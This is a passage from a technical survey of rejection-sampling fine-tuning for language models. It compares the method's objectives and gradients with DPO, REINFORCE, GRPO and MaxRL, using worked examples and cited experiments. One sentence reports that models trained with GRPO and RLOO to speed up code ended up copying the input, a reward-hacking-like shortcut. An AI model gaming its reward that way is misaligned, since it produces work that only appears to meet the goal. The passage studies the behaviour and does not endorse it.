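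*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) extends the link to other selection rules. Although the paper is about diffusion models, its result applies to any sampling distribution. If a rule accepts each response with some probability, the distribution of accepted responses solves the KL-penalized problem for a reward of $\alpha$ times the logarithm of that probability. A hard filter therefore corresponds to a reward of zero for a pass and minus infinity for a failure.

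Removing duplicates adds its own preference. In 100 samples from the example, A would appear about 10 times and B about 30 times. If engineers keep one copy of each, A and B become equally common in the training data. The rule raises the share of rare correct responses relative to common ones, so it helps A here only because A is rarer.

### What fine-tuning on the kept responses minimizes

Filtering produces training data, and the model still has to learn from it. The KL divergence from the filtered distribution to the trained policy splits into two parts:

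$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\log q(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_y q(y \mid x)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Training can't change the first sum, because $q$ is fixed once the sampling model and the check are chosen. The second sum, with its minus sign, is the average supervised loss on responses drawn from $q$. Ordinary fine-tuning on the kept responses therefore minimizes this divergence. In the example, the original policy has an average loss of 1.48 on the kept responses. A policy that matched $q$ exactly would still have a loss of 0.56, because $q$ gives probability to both A and B. The difference, 0.92, is the divergence of the filtered distribution from the original policy.

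The order of the two distributions matters when the match is imperfect. With the target first, usually called forward KL, the divergence is large if the policy gives very little probability to something common in the target. With the policy first, called reverse KL, it is large if the policy often produces something that the target excludes. Compare two imperfect policies:

- The first always answers B. Its forward KL is infinite because it never produces A, and its reverse KL is only 0.29.
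- The second is wrong 10% of the time and otherwise keeps A and B in the ratio 1 to 3. Its forward KL is only 0.11, and its reverse KL is infinite.

Fine-tuning on kept responses minimizes forward KL, so it favours the second policy. The loss pushes the model to keep every kind of correct answer in the data and penalizes some remaining errors only lightly. Kruszewski and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning under a KL penalty, which minimizes reverse KL to $\pi_\alpha$ and so tends to concentrate on fewer answers.

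Researchers compared training objectives ranging from forward KL to reverse KL on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean. The objectives near forward KL gave the highest pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) of all the methods they compared, and still raised the single-attempt success rate well above the original model's. Those near reverse KL matched reinforcement learning on single attempts, but the models trained with them failed in all 256 attempts on some problems that the original model occasionally solved.

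These experiments support the theory but do not test RFT directly, because the team drew new samples from the policy as it changed. Kruszewski's team points out that the check may reject most of RFT's fixed set of samples, and that the model can overfit to the few that remain. Overfitting to a small sample also limits the protection that forward KL gives to rare answers. If we draw ten samples in the example, there is a 35% chance that A never appears. The training data then contains no clear answer, and the loss does not encourage the model to keep producing one.

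### Reasoning as a hidden variable

RFT can also be understood through expectation-maximization, the procedure ReST-EM is named after. Statisticians use it when a variable in their model is missing from the data, such as the group each measurement belongs to. The E-step uses the current model to calculate the probability of each value of the missing variable, given the data. The M-step refits the model using those probabilities as weights.

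In *BRiTE*, Zhong, Yin and colleagues (2025) apply this method to language models by treating the reasoning $z$ as the hidden variable. A training problem often comes with a known answer but no record of how to reach it. The quantity to maximize is the logarithm of the pass rate, which sums over all combinations of reasoning and answer:

$$\log P(\text{pass} \mid x,\theta) = \log \sum_{z,y} \pi_\theta(z,y \mid x)\,P(\text{pass} \mid x,z,y)$$

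The E-step finds the current model's distribution over reasoning and answers, given that the response passed. This is the filtered distribution, so sampling and filtering carry out the E-step without calculating the distribution's probabilities. The M-step is fine-tuning on the kept responses.

The account also explains why imitation can raise the pass rate. For a given prompt, the new policy's pass rate is always at least $e^{-\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)}$. In the example, the divergence starts at 0.92, which gives a minimum of 0.40, the original pass rate. If training lowers the divergence to 0.22, the pass rate must be at least 0.80. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves a related but looser bound on the expected 0/1 reward, and *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that this bound loosens further as the policy moves away from the one that produced the samples.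 When the policy in the example matches $q$ exactly, the looser bound guarantees a pass rate of only 0.77, although the true rate is 1.

The guarantee covers a training prompt for which engineers can measure the full divergence. Real training has a finite set of samples and uses the same weights for every prompt, so improving results on one problem may worsen them on another. Zhong's team proves that the gap to the best achievable objective shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T rounds, but only if the objective is concave, which rules out local peaks lower than the highest one. A neural network's objective is not guaranteed to be concave, and without concavity they prove only a weaker result.

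A pass/fail filter favors methods of reasoning in proportion to how often they produce correct answers, even though it checks only the final answer and ranks all passing responses equally. Suppose a model uses a sound method 20% of the time, with a 90% chance of a correct answer, and guesses the other 80% of the time, with a 10% chance. Out of every 100 samples, the sound method produces 18 correct answers on average and guessing produces 8, so the sound method accounts for 69% of the responses kept for training.

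Guessing still makes up 31% of the data, which helps explain why a second round can be useful. On new problems, a model that has learned to guess still guesses wrong most of the time, so a second filter removes most of those guesses. If the model used the two methods in their new proportions, with the same success rates, the sound method would make up 95% of the kept responses in the second round. If the model instead learned to reproduce $q$ exactly, every response would pass and filtering again would change nothing.

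A better E-step may also help. Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to write reasoning that makes the known answer probable, instead of relying on sampling to produce a correct answer. They then fine-tuned the original model on that reasoning. Across four models and two mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was 0.8 to 5.0 points higher than with rejection sampling that kept one of 30 attempts.

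### Pairing correct and incorrect responses

Engineers can also use the failed responses by pairing each with a correct response to the same prompt. The example allows four such pairs: A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D. No pair contains both A and B, so the ordering is the same as in RFT.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov's team introduced, trains a policy on pairs without a separate reward model. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

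$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $\alpha$ is the penalty strength from before, which most papers write as $\beta$. Each fraction measures how much more or less probable a response has become since training began.

The loss follows from the solution to the KL-penalized problem. Rafailov and colleagues assume a standard model of human choices, in which the probability of preferring one response to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. They rewrite each reward in terms of the policy that would be optimal for it. The term $Z_\alpha(x)$, which is hard to compute, cancels in the difference because both responses answer the same prompt.

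For the pair A and C with $\alpha = 0.1$, both fractions are 1 before training and the loss is 0.69. If A's probability doubles from 0.10 to 0.20 and C's halves, the loss falls to 0.63. It also falls to 0.63 if A's probability halves to 0.05 and C's drops to an eighth of its original value. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so training can lower the loss while making the correct answer less likely. With a correctness check, training also has no natural stopping point, because the correct response wins every comparison and a wider gap always lowers the loss.

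Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) observed this problem in practice in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and formed ten pairs per problem. Problems without a wrong solution supplied no pairs, so in later rounds they raised the sampling temperature to get more mistakes. Plain DPO widened the probability gap between correct and incorrect solutions but made the correct ones less probable. Adding a supervised loss on the correct solution, the loss RFT uses, made correct solutions more probable and incorrect ones less probable.

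Fine-tuning on the correct solutions alone raised the probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the correct ones. Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem usually share a format and many steps, so training on one can make the other more probable too, at the expense of unrelated text. Removing a wrong response from the data therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will produce it less often.

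Correctness pairs also leave out differences in quality between two correct answers. *Ada-RS* (2026) uses graded rewards to choose pairs for DPO, accepting each pair with a probability that rises exponentially with the difference in reward. With 0/1 rewards, that difference is the same for every pair of a correct and an incorrect response, so each pair would have the same chance of being accepted, whether the incorrect response was nearly right or nonsense.

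### Whether RFT is a preference method

Some authors use the term broadly enough to include RFT. The 2024 survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* lists RFT as the simplest method that learns preferences from single responses. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes rejection sampling in preference fine-tuning, although his version filters with a reward model. Rafailov's team describes supervised fine-tuning on good human demonstrations as the most straightforward approach to preference learning, a standard by which almost any training on carefully chosen text would count.

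RFT has a stronger claim to expressing a preference than training on human demonstrations does. If a model trained on its own unfiltered samples, its target would be the policy it already had, and nothing would change apart from sampling noise. So when fine-tuning starts from the model that produced the samples, the filter determines the direction of the change. Human demonstrations, by contrast, also bring in their writers' vocabulary, methods and knowledge. RFT's target is also the limiting solution of a reward-maximization problem, the same kind of problem DPO is derived from.

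The training step, however, lacks most of what people associate with learning from preferences. The check scores each response on its own, and pairing the responses afterwards adds no information. Each response either passes or fails, so a program that fails one test out of fifty counts the same as an empty file. Rejected responses never enter the loss, which the survey describes as a weakness because the model can't learn from them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that excluding them also has an advantage, because the objective then has an upper bound, which keeps training stable.

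The term "preference method" fits RFT's target reasonably well, but not its training step, which is imitation. The term would mislead readers who take it to mean that the model has learned which correct answers people would rather read. In the four-response example, a perfectly trained model would still give the muddled answer three times out of four.

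## What filtering does to the gradient

Each round of RFT trains the model toward the filtered distribution in many small steps. Each step follows a gradient, which gives how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the quantity being optimized. The first step of a round is nearly the same as a step of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method of reinforcement learning. The two methods can differ in how much each prompt counts, and they differ more once the policy has moved away from the one that produced the samples.

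### REINFORCE with a pass/fail reward

For one prompt, the pass rate is the total probability of the passing responses:

$$p_\theta(x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,c(x,y)$$

The check $c$ does not depend on the weights, so only $\pi_\theta$ changes when the weights do. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, which means that $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Therefore

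$$\nabla p_\theta(x) = \sum_y c(x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[c(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The last expression is an average over the policy's own responses, so a program can estimate it by drawing N of them:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(x,y_i)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Filtering by correctness amounts to REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A failing response's gradient is multiplied by zero. A passing response contributes $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, which is the step that supervised fine-tuning takes when $y_i$ is the target, so the whole update is a supervised update on the model's own correct responses. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) state as a proposition that fine-tuning on valid samples from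 the current policy has the same update direction as REINFORCE with binary rewards.

In the four-response example from the previous section, suppose the policy has one adjustable score per response and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The gradient of the pass rate $p$ with respect to the score of response $y$ is then $\pi(y)(c(y) - p)$, with $p = 0.40$.

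| Response | Probability | Check | Gradient of p | Gradient of log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clear | 0.10 | pass | +0.06 | +0.15 |
| B: correct and muddled | 0.30 | pass | +0.18 | +0.45 |
| C: wrong and fluent | 0.45 | fail | −0.18 | −0.45 |
| D: wrong and muddled | 0.15 | fail | −0.06 | −0.15 |

The scores of C and D fall although neither response contributes to the update. In a real network, the scores of wrong answers that resemble right ones may rise instead, as Pang's team observed.

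### What the divisor changes

The last column of the table is the column before it divided by the pass rate, 0.40. For a single prompt, the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. With many prompts, the division changes each prompt's relative weight in the total gradient, because each prompt has its own pass rate.

REINFORCE divides the sum over successes by N, the number of samples. Ordinary fine-tuning code averages over the examples it receives, which for one prompt means dividing by K, the number of successes. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, prove that averaging over successes follows the gradient of log p instead of p:

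$$\nabla\log p_\theta(x) = \frac{\sum_y c\,\nabla\pi_\theta}{\sum_y c\,\pi_\theta} = \frac{\sum_y c\,\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta}{\sum_y c\,\pi_\theta} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big|\,y \text{ passes}\big]$$

The final expression is the average supervised gradient over passing responses. Sampling until a fixed number of responses pass, then averaging their gradients, therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of log p.

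Most programs draw a fixed number of samples instead, and sometimes none of them passes. If there is at least one success, the average over successes still has the expected value $\nabla\log p$. If there is none, which happens with probability $(1-p)^N$, the program makes no update. The expected update is therefore

$$\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)\,\nabla\log p = \frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla p$$

The fraction is the weight that the method puts on the gradient of the pass rate p. As the number of samples N grows, the weight approaches 1/p, which is the weight from maximizing log p. For a prompt that the policy almost never solves, it approaches N, so with eight samples a prompt's weight is at most eight times its weight under REINFORCE.

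GRPO has a third weighting. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Davis and Recht analyse an idealized version, which uses the true mean and standard deviation and leaves out the small constant that GRPO adds to avoid dividing by zero. A 0/1 reward has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and subtracting the mean has no effect on average (the reason comes below), so the expected update is

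$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big)$$

The table compares the weights for a prompt that the policy solves half the time and one that it solves one time in 20.

| Method | Quantity it increases | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, idealized | 2 arcsin √p | 2 | 4.6 |
| Average over successes, N = 8 | close to log p | 2.0 | 6.7 |
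| Sampling until enough successes | log p | 2 | 20 |

A prompt's effect on the update depends on both its weight and the gradient of p, which is small when p is small. Suppose one adjustable number u sets the pass rate through $p = \sigma(u)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function used in the DPO loss. The gradient of p is then $p(1-p)$, or 0.25 for the medium prompt and 0.0475 for the hard one. Multiplying by the weights gives updates for the medium and hard prompts, respectively, of 0.25 and 0.05 for REINFORCE, 0.50 and 0.22 for GRPO, 0.50 and 0.32 for averaging over eight samples' successes, and 0.50 and 0.95 for log p. Of the four methods, only the exact log p gradient gives the hard prompt a larger update than the medium one.

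GRPO's weight also rises again for easy prompts. It is 4.6 at p = 0.95, where the weight for log p is only 1.05.

### Pooled and per-prompt averaging

The result for log p assumes that each prompt's successes are averaged separately. RFT usually pools the kept responses from all prompts into one dataset and averages over the dataset, which removes the extra weight on hard prompts.

With eight samples each, the medium prompt yields four kept responses on average and the hard one 0.4. In the pooled dataset, about ten of every 11 examples come from the medium prompt. Each prompt's expected contribution is now $N\nabla p$, divided by one total that all prompts share. With many prompts, the first step is approximately

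$$\frac{\sum_x \nabla p(x)}{\sum_x p(x)} = \nabla\log\sum_x p(x)$$

Fine-tuning on the correct samples from all prompts pooled together increases the logarithm of the average pass rate. The gradient of that logarithm points in the same direction as the gradient of the average pass rate, so pooling weights prompts as REINFORCE does. Averaging the loss within each prompt first increases the average of the logarithms of the pass rates instead, which gives hard prompts more weight.

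*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) describes the same difference for one group of samples. When K of N samples pass, REINFORCE multiplies the average successful gradient by K/N, while averaging over successes multiplies it by 1. With one success out of eight, averaging over successes therefore moves the model eight times as far, which makes the update noisier. At p = 0.05 and N = 8, a group contains a success only 34% of the time, and in 83% of those cases it contains exactly one. In those single-success groups, the size and direction of the update depend entirely on one response, which may be a false pass.

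The selection rules described earlier fall between the two weightings. From 64 samples, the medium prompt would yield 32 passing responses on average and the hard one 3.2. The cap of ten per problem that Singh's team used would reduce the ratio between these counts from ten to about three. Keeping one randomly chosen success per solved prompt gives the same expected first step as per-prompt averaging, apart from a factor common to all prompts. Rejection sampling therefore maximizes log p only in some implementations, depending on how the code averages the loss.

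### Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue that log p is what training on checkable problems should have been maximizing all along. Their starting point is a series for the logarithm:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that k independent samples all fail, which is 1 minus pass@k. Taking gradients gives

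$$\nabla\log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

REINFORCE keeps only the first term, pass@1. The later terms matter most for hard prompts, where more attempts still raise the chance of success considerably.

Tajwar and colleagues prove that averaging over the successes among N samples gives an unbiased estimate of the first N terms of this series. Since the gradient of pass@k is $k(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla p$, those terms add up to a weight of $1 + (1-p) + \dots + (1-p)^{N-1}$, which equals the fraction derived above. At p = 0.05, the first eight terms are 1, 0.95, 0.90 and so on, which sum to 6.7. Drawing more samples only reduces the noise in the estimate under REINFORCE, but in their method, MaxRL, it also brings the objective closer to log p. MaxRL changes one line of a standard program.

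The first test of MaxRL was on image classification, where the exact gradient of log p can be computed because the model assigns a probability directly to the correct label. When pass rates started low, REINFORCE made little progress even with many samples per image. MaxRL came close to exact maximum-likelihood training once it had enough samples.

A second experiment trained a transformer with 3 million parameters on a million different mazes. It compared MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that subtracts the average reward of the other samples from each sample's reward. RLOO with 128 samples per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4 at every value of k in pass@k. GRPO with 128 samples did worse than MaxRL with 16.

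The ranking took longer to appear when the data was limited. The team trained a 360-million-parameter language model on GSM8K for up to 50 passes through the training set. GRPO and RLOO reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about ten passes, and MaxRL overtook them at about 30. This is consistent with the mathematics, because REINFORCE follows the gradient of the average pass rate and so raises it fastest for one small step of a given length. Any advantage of log p in average accuracy has to build up over many steps, as hard prompts become solvable.

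In the largest experiment, the team trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 samples per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, it also improved pass@k over both the original model and the GRPO-trained one. The MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models to find a correct answer.

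That figure measures the compute needed to use the finished model, and it assumes a perfect check that picks the correct answer from the samples. Proof checkers come close to that, unit tests less so. A user who asks for one answer would see a much smaller difference or none. All the methods trained on fresh samples throughout, so the experiments support averaging over successes during reinforcement learning but do not show what it would do for RFT on a stored dataset.

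### Whether log p is the right objective

Tajwar and colleagues argue partly by analogy. When a classifier's output is differentiable, practitioners almost always maximize the logarithm of the correct label's probability rather than the probability itself. A language model that reasons before answering also assigns some probability to the correct answer, but practitioners can't compute it directly because it sums over all possible reasoning, so they use reinforcement learning. On this view, they end up maximizing the probability itself only because they use reinforcement learning.

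Davis and Recht had reached nearly the same mathematics a few months earlier but drew the opposite conclusion, writing that they see no reason to prefer any rescaling of p to p itself. With a single prompt, maximizing p, log p or arcsin √p is the same problem, since each increases whenever the others do. With many prompts and a flexible enough model, all three objectives have the same solution, in which every response passes. Davis and Recht compare choosing a rescaling to choosing between two standard classifier losses, which usually give similar results with enough data, and they expect the best rescaling to depend on the task.

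They also question the likelihood interpretation. Maximum likelihood training makes observed data more probable, and log p is the log-likelihood of an observation only if there is a single correct answer to observe. Tajwar's argument still holds for a mathematics problem with a known final answer, because the answer is the observed label and the reasoning is a hidden variable, as in the expectation-maximization account. For code, thousands of different programs may pass the tests, and nobody has observed any particular one. One can still maximize the log probability of passing, but the analogy with ordinary supervised learning is weaker.

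Neither argument from the ideal solution settles what to do in practice, because real training stops long before every response passes. Until then, the weighting determines which prompts improve first, and the experiments suggest that this can matter a great deal. Zheng uses an adjustable weight, $p^{-\gamma}$. Setting γ to 0 gives REINFORCE, setting it to 1 gives log p, and higher values favour hard prompts even more. He shows that the best γ for a limited amount of training depends on the evaluation measure, on how easily each prompt's pass rate changes, and on noise, which grows as rare successes receive more weight. He supports this with derivations and a stylized example, but no training runs. Still, his result is consistent with Davis and Recht's view that log p has no special status and with Tajwar's finding that log p often works better than p.

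The idea also extends to rewards between 0 and 1. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) treats such a reward as a series of pass/fail checks, one for each threshold it might exceed. The method maximizes the log-probability of exceeding a threshold, averaged over all thresholds. In a group of samples, each threshold has one unit of credit, which the samples that exceed it share equally. Suppose four programs receive rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. All four share the credit for thresholds up to 0.2, the last two share it from 0.2 to 0.6, and the last program gets all of it above 0.6. Their weights are 0.05, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.65, compared with 0.05, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 under REINFORCE.

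With 0/1 rewards, the method reduces to MaxRL. When the method was used to train a model to make code run faster, the best of 1,024 attempts ran up to 7.7 times as fast, while models trained with GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the input. In maze navigation, the method learned from a starting policy that succeeded 0.01% of the time, where the methods based on average reward failed.

### Subtracting a baseline

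GRPO and RLOO seem to differ from RFT more basically, because they also use failures. Both subtract a baseline, typically the group's average reward, from each sample's reward before multiplying by the gradient. If the baseline equals the pass rate p, a success has weight 1 − p and a failure has weight −p, so the update explicitly makes sampled failures less probable.

On average, however, this changes nothing. Probabilities always sum to one, so the sum of their gradients is zero:

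$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)] = \sum_y \nabla\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Subtracting a constant b from every reward subtracts b times zero from the expected update:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(c(x,y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla p_\theta(x)$$

In the four-response example, suppose the program draws a single sample and it is C, a failure. Without a baseline, no scores change, but with a baseline of 0.40, C's score falls by 0.22. If the sample is B, its score rises by 0.70 without the baseline and by 0.42 with it. Averaged over all samples, B's score rises by 0.18 and C's falls by 0.18 with or without the baseline, as in the first table.

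In the expected first step, RFT therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers, just as reinforcement learning does. Any difference between their results must come from finite samples, normalization, clipping or stale data.

A baseline changes the variance of a gradient estimated from a finite sample. In the example where one number u sets the pass rate, a baseline of p removes all the variance at p = 0.5, because a pass and a failure then lead to the same update. The same baseline lowers the variance by only 10% at p = 0.05 and increases it at p = 0.9. Tajwar and colleagues likewise find no theoretical guarantee that a baseline helps their method, though in their measurements it generally reduced the variance, especially with few samples.

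Normalization can turn a harmless baseline into a change of objective. The identity requires that the baseline not depend on the response it is subtracted for. A group average depends on it slightly, since the group includes the response, and this shrinks the expected REINFORCE update by a factor of (N − 1)/N. The factor is the same for every prompt, so it does little harm. GRPO's standard deviation differs between prompts, which produces its arcsine objective. In the practical version of MaxRL, Tajwar and colleagues subtract a baseline but skip groups without any success. Those groups would have contributed to the average update, so skipping them removes one term from the series. With eight samples, this lowers the weight at p = 0.05 from 6.7 to 6.0.

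Clipping can affect training only when a program takes several steps on the same samples. GRPO takes its clipping rule from an older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which divides the current probability of what the policy sampled by its probability at the time of sampling. A success stops contributing to the gradient once this ratio has risen above 1 by a set margin, for instance 20%, and a failure stops contributing once the ratio has fallen below 1 by the same margin. The ratio is exactly 1 before the first update, so clipping has no effect on that step.

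### After the first update

RFT takes many such steps. After the first, the policy $\pi_\theta$ is no longer the policy $\pi_0$ that produced the data, and the average over stored successes is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[c(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = p_0\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $p_0$ is the original pass rate and $q$ is the filtered distribution. This is no longer the gradient of the current pass rate. Its effect is to fit the policy to $q$, which stays fixed for the rest of the round, by reducing the forward KL divergence.

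One can also write the same update as an average over the current policy's responses, where a passing response has reward $\pi_0(y \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ instead of 1. A passing response therefore gets more weight the less likely it has become since sampling. Corrêa and colleagues use this relation to treat fine-tuning on old samples as a special case of REINFORCE. That description is accurate only if the reward includes this ratio, which makes the reward depend on the policy itself.

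The factor changes where training ends. In the four-response example, B is initially three times as probable as A. Both methods first increase this ratio because B's score has the larger gradient. Exact REINFORCE, recalculated from the current policy at every step, keeps increasing it, and B is about 12 times as probable as A when the pass rate reaches 90%. Fine-tuning on the fixed set eventually reverses the increase, because the policy's probability for A falls too low relative to A's share of the data, and the ratio ends at three to one.

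Corrêa's team tested the stored-data version over several rounds. They had Qwen3 4B solve planning puzzles, then fine-tuned each new generation on the shortest valid plan that any generation so far had found for each puzzle. After five generations, the number of solved puzzles had roughly tripled in two domains and risen fivefold in the third. The team evaluated on the same 1,000 puzzles per domain that supplied the training data, so some of this gain may come from memorizing solutions. However, later generations also found much longer plans than the original model did, which memorizing early solutions can't explain.

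Old samples also break the baseline identity, which holds only for responses drawn from the current policy. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* works out what happens instead. With 0/1 rewards and a baseline b, training on samples from $\pi_0$ minimizes, up to a constant,

$$p_0\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta) - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The first term is RFT's loss. A positive baseline adds the second term, which rewards the policy for moving away from the distribution that produced the samples. The policy can lower this loss without limit by driving the probability of any stored failure toward zero. This can't happen with fresh samples, because a response that has become very improbable is rarely sampled. When the team trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on GSM8K with old samples, plain REINFORCE lost substantial accuracy as the data aged, and PPO stopped improving. RFT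 has the stability noted earlier because its loss lacks the second term.

### A lower bound on the pass rate

Fitting a fixed distribution still has a guaranteed connection to the reward. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, derive the looser of the two lower bounds mentioned earlier from an older result in reinforcement learning. They first write the current pass rate as an average over the old samples, with each response weighted by how much its probability has changed:

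$$p_\theta = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\,c(x,y)\right]$$

For any positive number u, $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$p_\theta \;\ge\; p_0\left(1 + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The average of $\log\pi_\theta$ over kept responses is the only part of the lower bound on the pass rate that training can change. This average is the supervised objective, so lowering the supervised loss raises the bound.

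The two sides are equal when the policy hasn't moved, since $u = 1 + \log u$ only at $u = 1$. The bound loosens as the ratios move away from 1. If a correct response becomes 10% more probable, the gap between $u$ and $1 + \log u$ is less than 0.005. If it becomes 20 times as probable, the gap is about 16. A policy that fits $q$ perfectly makes every correct response $1/p_0$ times as probable as before. For a prompt with an original pass rate of 0.05, the bound then guarantees a pass rate of only 0.20, compared with 0.77 in the four-response example, where the original pass rate was 0.40. The bound is therefore loosest on hard prompts, where a successful round changes the policy most.

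Qin and Springenberg illustrate the problem with a loose bound using a choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right lever always does. A policy that picks at random and keeps only its successes has twice as many right pulls as left pulls in its data. After fine-tuning on that data, it pulls the right lever two thirds of the time, and its average reward is 5/6, below the maximum of 1.

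This can't happen with complete responses and a consistent check, because each response then always passes or always fails, and fitting $q$ removes every failure. It can happen with a choice made early in a response, like the previous section's choice between a sound method and guessing. Further rounds help there in the same way. A second round of the lever game would raise the average reward to 0.90, and a third to 0.94.

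### Importance weighting

A more direct correction is importance weighting, which multiplies each stored success by the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)$. This makes the update an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the current pass rate again. In the lever game, the weight on right pulls grows as the policy becomes more likely to make them, until the policy makes no other pulls.

These ratios are noisy because a response's ratio is the product of the ratios of all its tokens. If each of 500 tokens has become 2% more probable, the response has a weight of about 20,000, and if each has become 2% less probable, its weight is about 0.00004. A few responses can then determine the whole update. Practitioners therefore clip the ratios, which reduces the noise but makes the estimate somewhat less accurate. Qin and Springenberg calculate the weights from a delayed copy of the policy and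 clip or smooth them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* gives old successes a weight of 1, as RFT does, and gives old failures the ratio capped at 1, so a failure has little effect once the policy has become much less likely to produce it.

Qin and Springenberg tested their version by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 curated solutions. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it scored 66.7%, compared with 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, a difference of three problems out of 30. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the scores were almost equal, at 94.8% and 94.4%. In simulated robot control, importance weighting improved results only slightly on most tasks. The 1,000 solutions came from a different model whose probabilities the team couldn't calculate, so they substituted the starting model's. With RFT, engineers could record the true probabilities while sampling.

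Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start from the same kind of ratio but apply a simpler correction to fine-tuning on solutions from a fixed dataset. When the supervised gradient for a target solution is written as an average over the policy's own responses, it contains the factor $1/\pi_\theta$, so improbable targets receive very large weights. To cancel this factor, they multiply each token's loss by its current probability. With this change, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 31.6%, compared with 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning.

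The reweighting method does not transfer reliably to other subjects. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that after training on 10,000 medical questions with this method, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score fell from 31.4% to 29.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 33.4%. With 100,000 questions, the reweighted model scored 38.1% and the ordinary one 35.7%. The paper also reports that the reweighted model drifts far from the original, because tokens that are already probable receive more weight and become even more probable. Adding a KL penalty raised the score with 10,000 training questions to 42.0%.

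Wu's results and Tajwar's seem to conflict. Multiplying the supervised gradient of a whole response by that response's probability turns the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$ into the gradient of $\pi_\theta$, so Wu's correction moves the objective from a logarithm toward a plain probability. MaxRL moves it the other way, yet both methods improve accuracy in mathematics. A likely explanation is that low probability has different causes in the two settings. A fixed solution written by someone else contains many tokens that are improbable only because of its wording, and a logarithmic objective puts weight on reproducing them. The pass rate includes every correct response, however it is worded, so a low pass rate indicates a problem that the model finds hard. RFT data resembles Tajwar's setting in this respect, since the model wrote the responses itself and their wording is already probable.

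## What is lost by training only on successes

RFT trains on only some of the samples it generates. In one experiment described below, the policy generated 19,200 responses, and 7,961 of them entered the fine-tuning set. On average, discarding failures doesn't change the first step of training, because a baseline has no effect on the expected update. But failures can still matter in practice, because training draws only a few samples per prompt, takes many steps and often reuses old samples.

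### What a failed response can add

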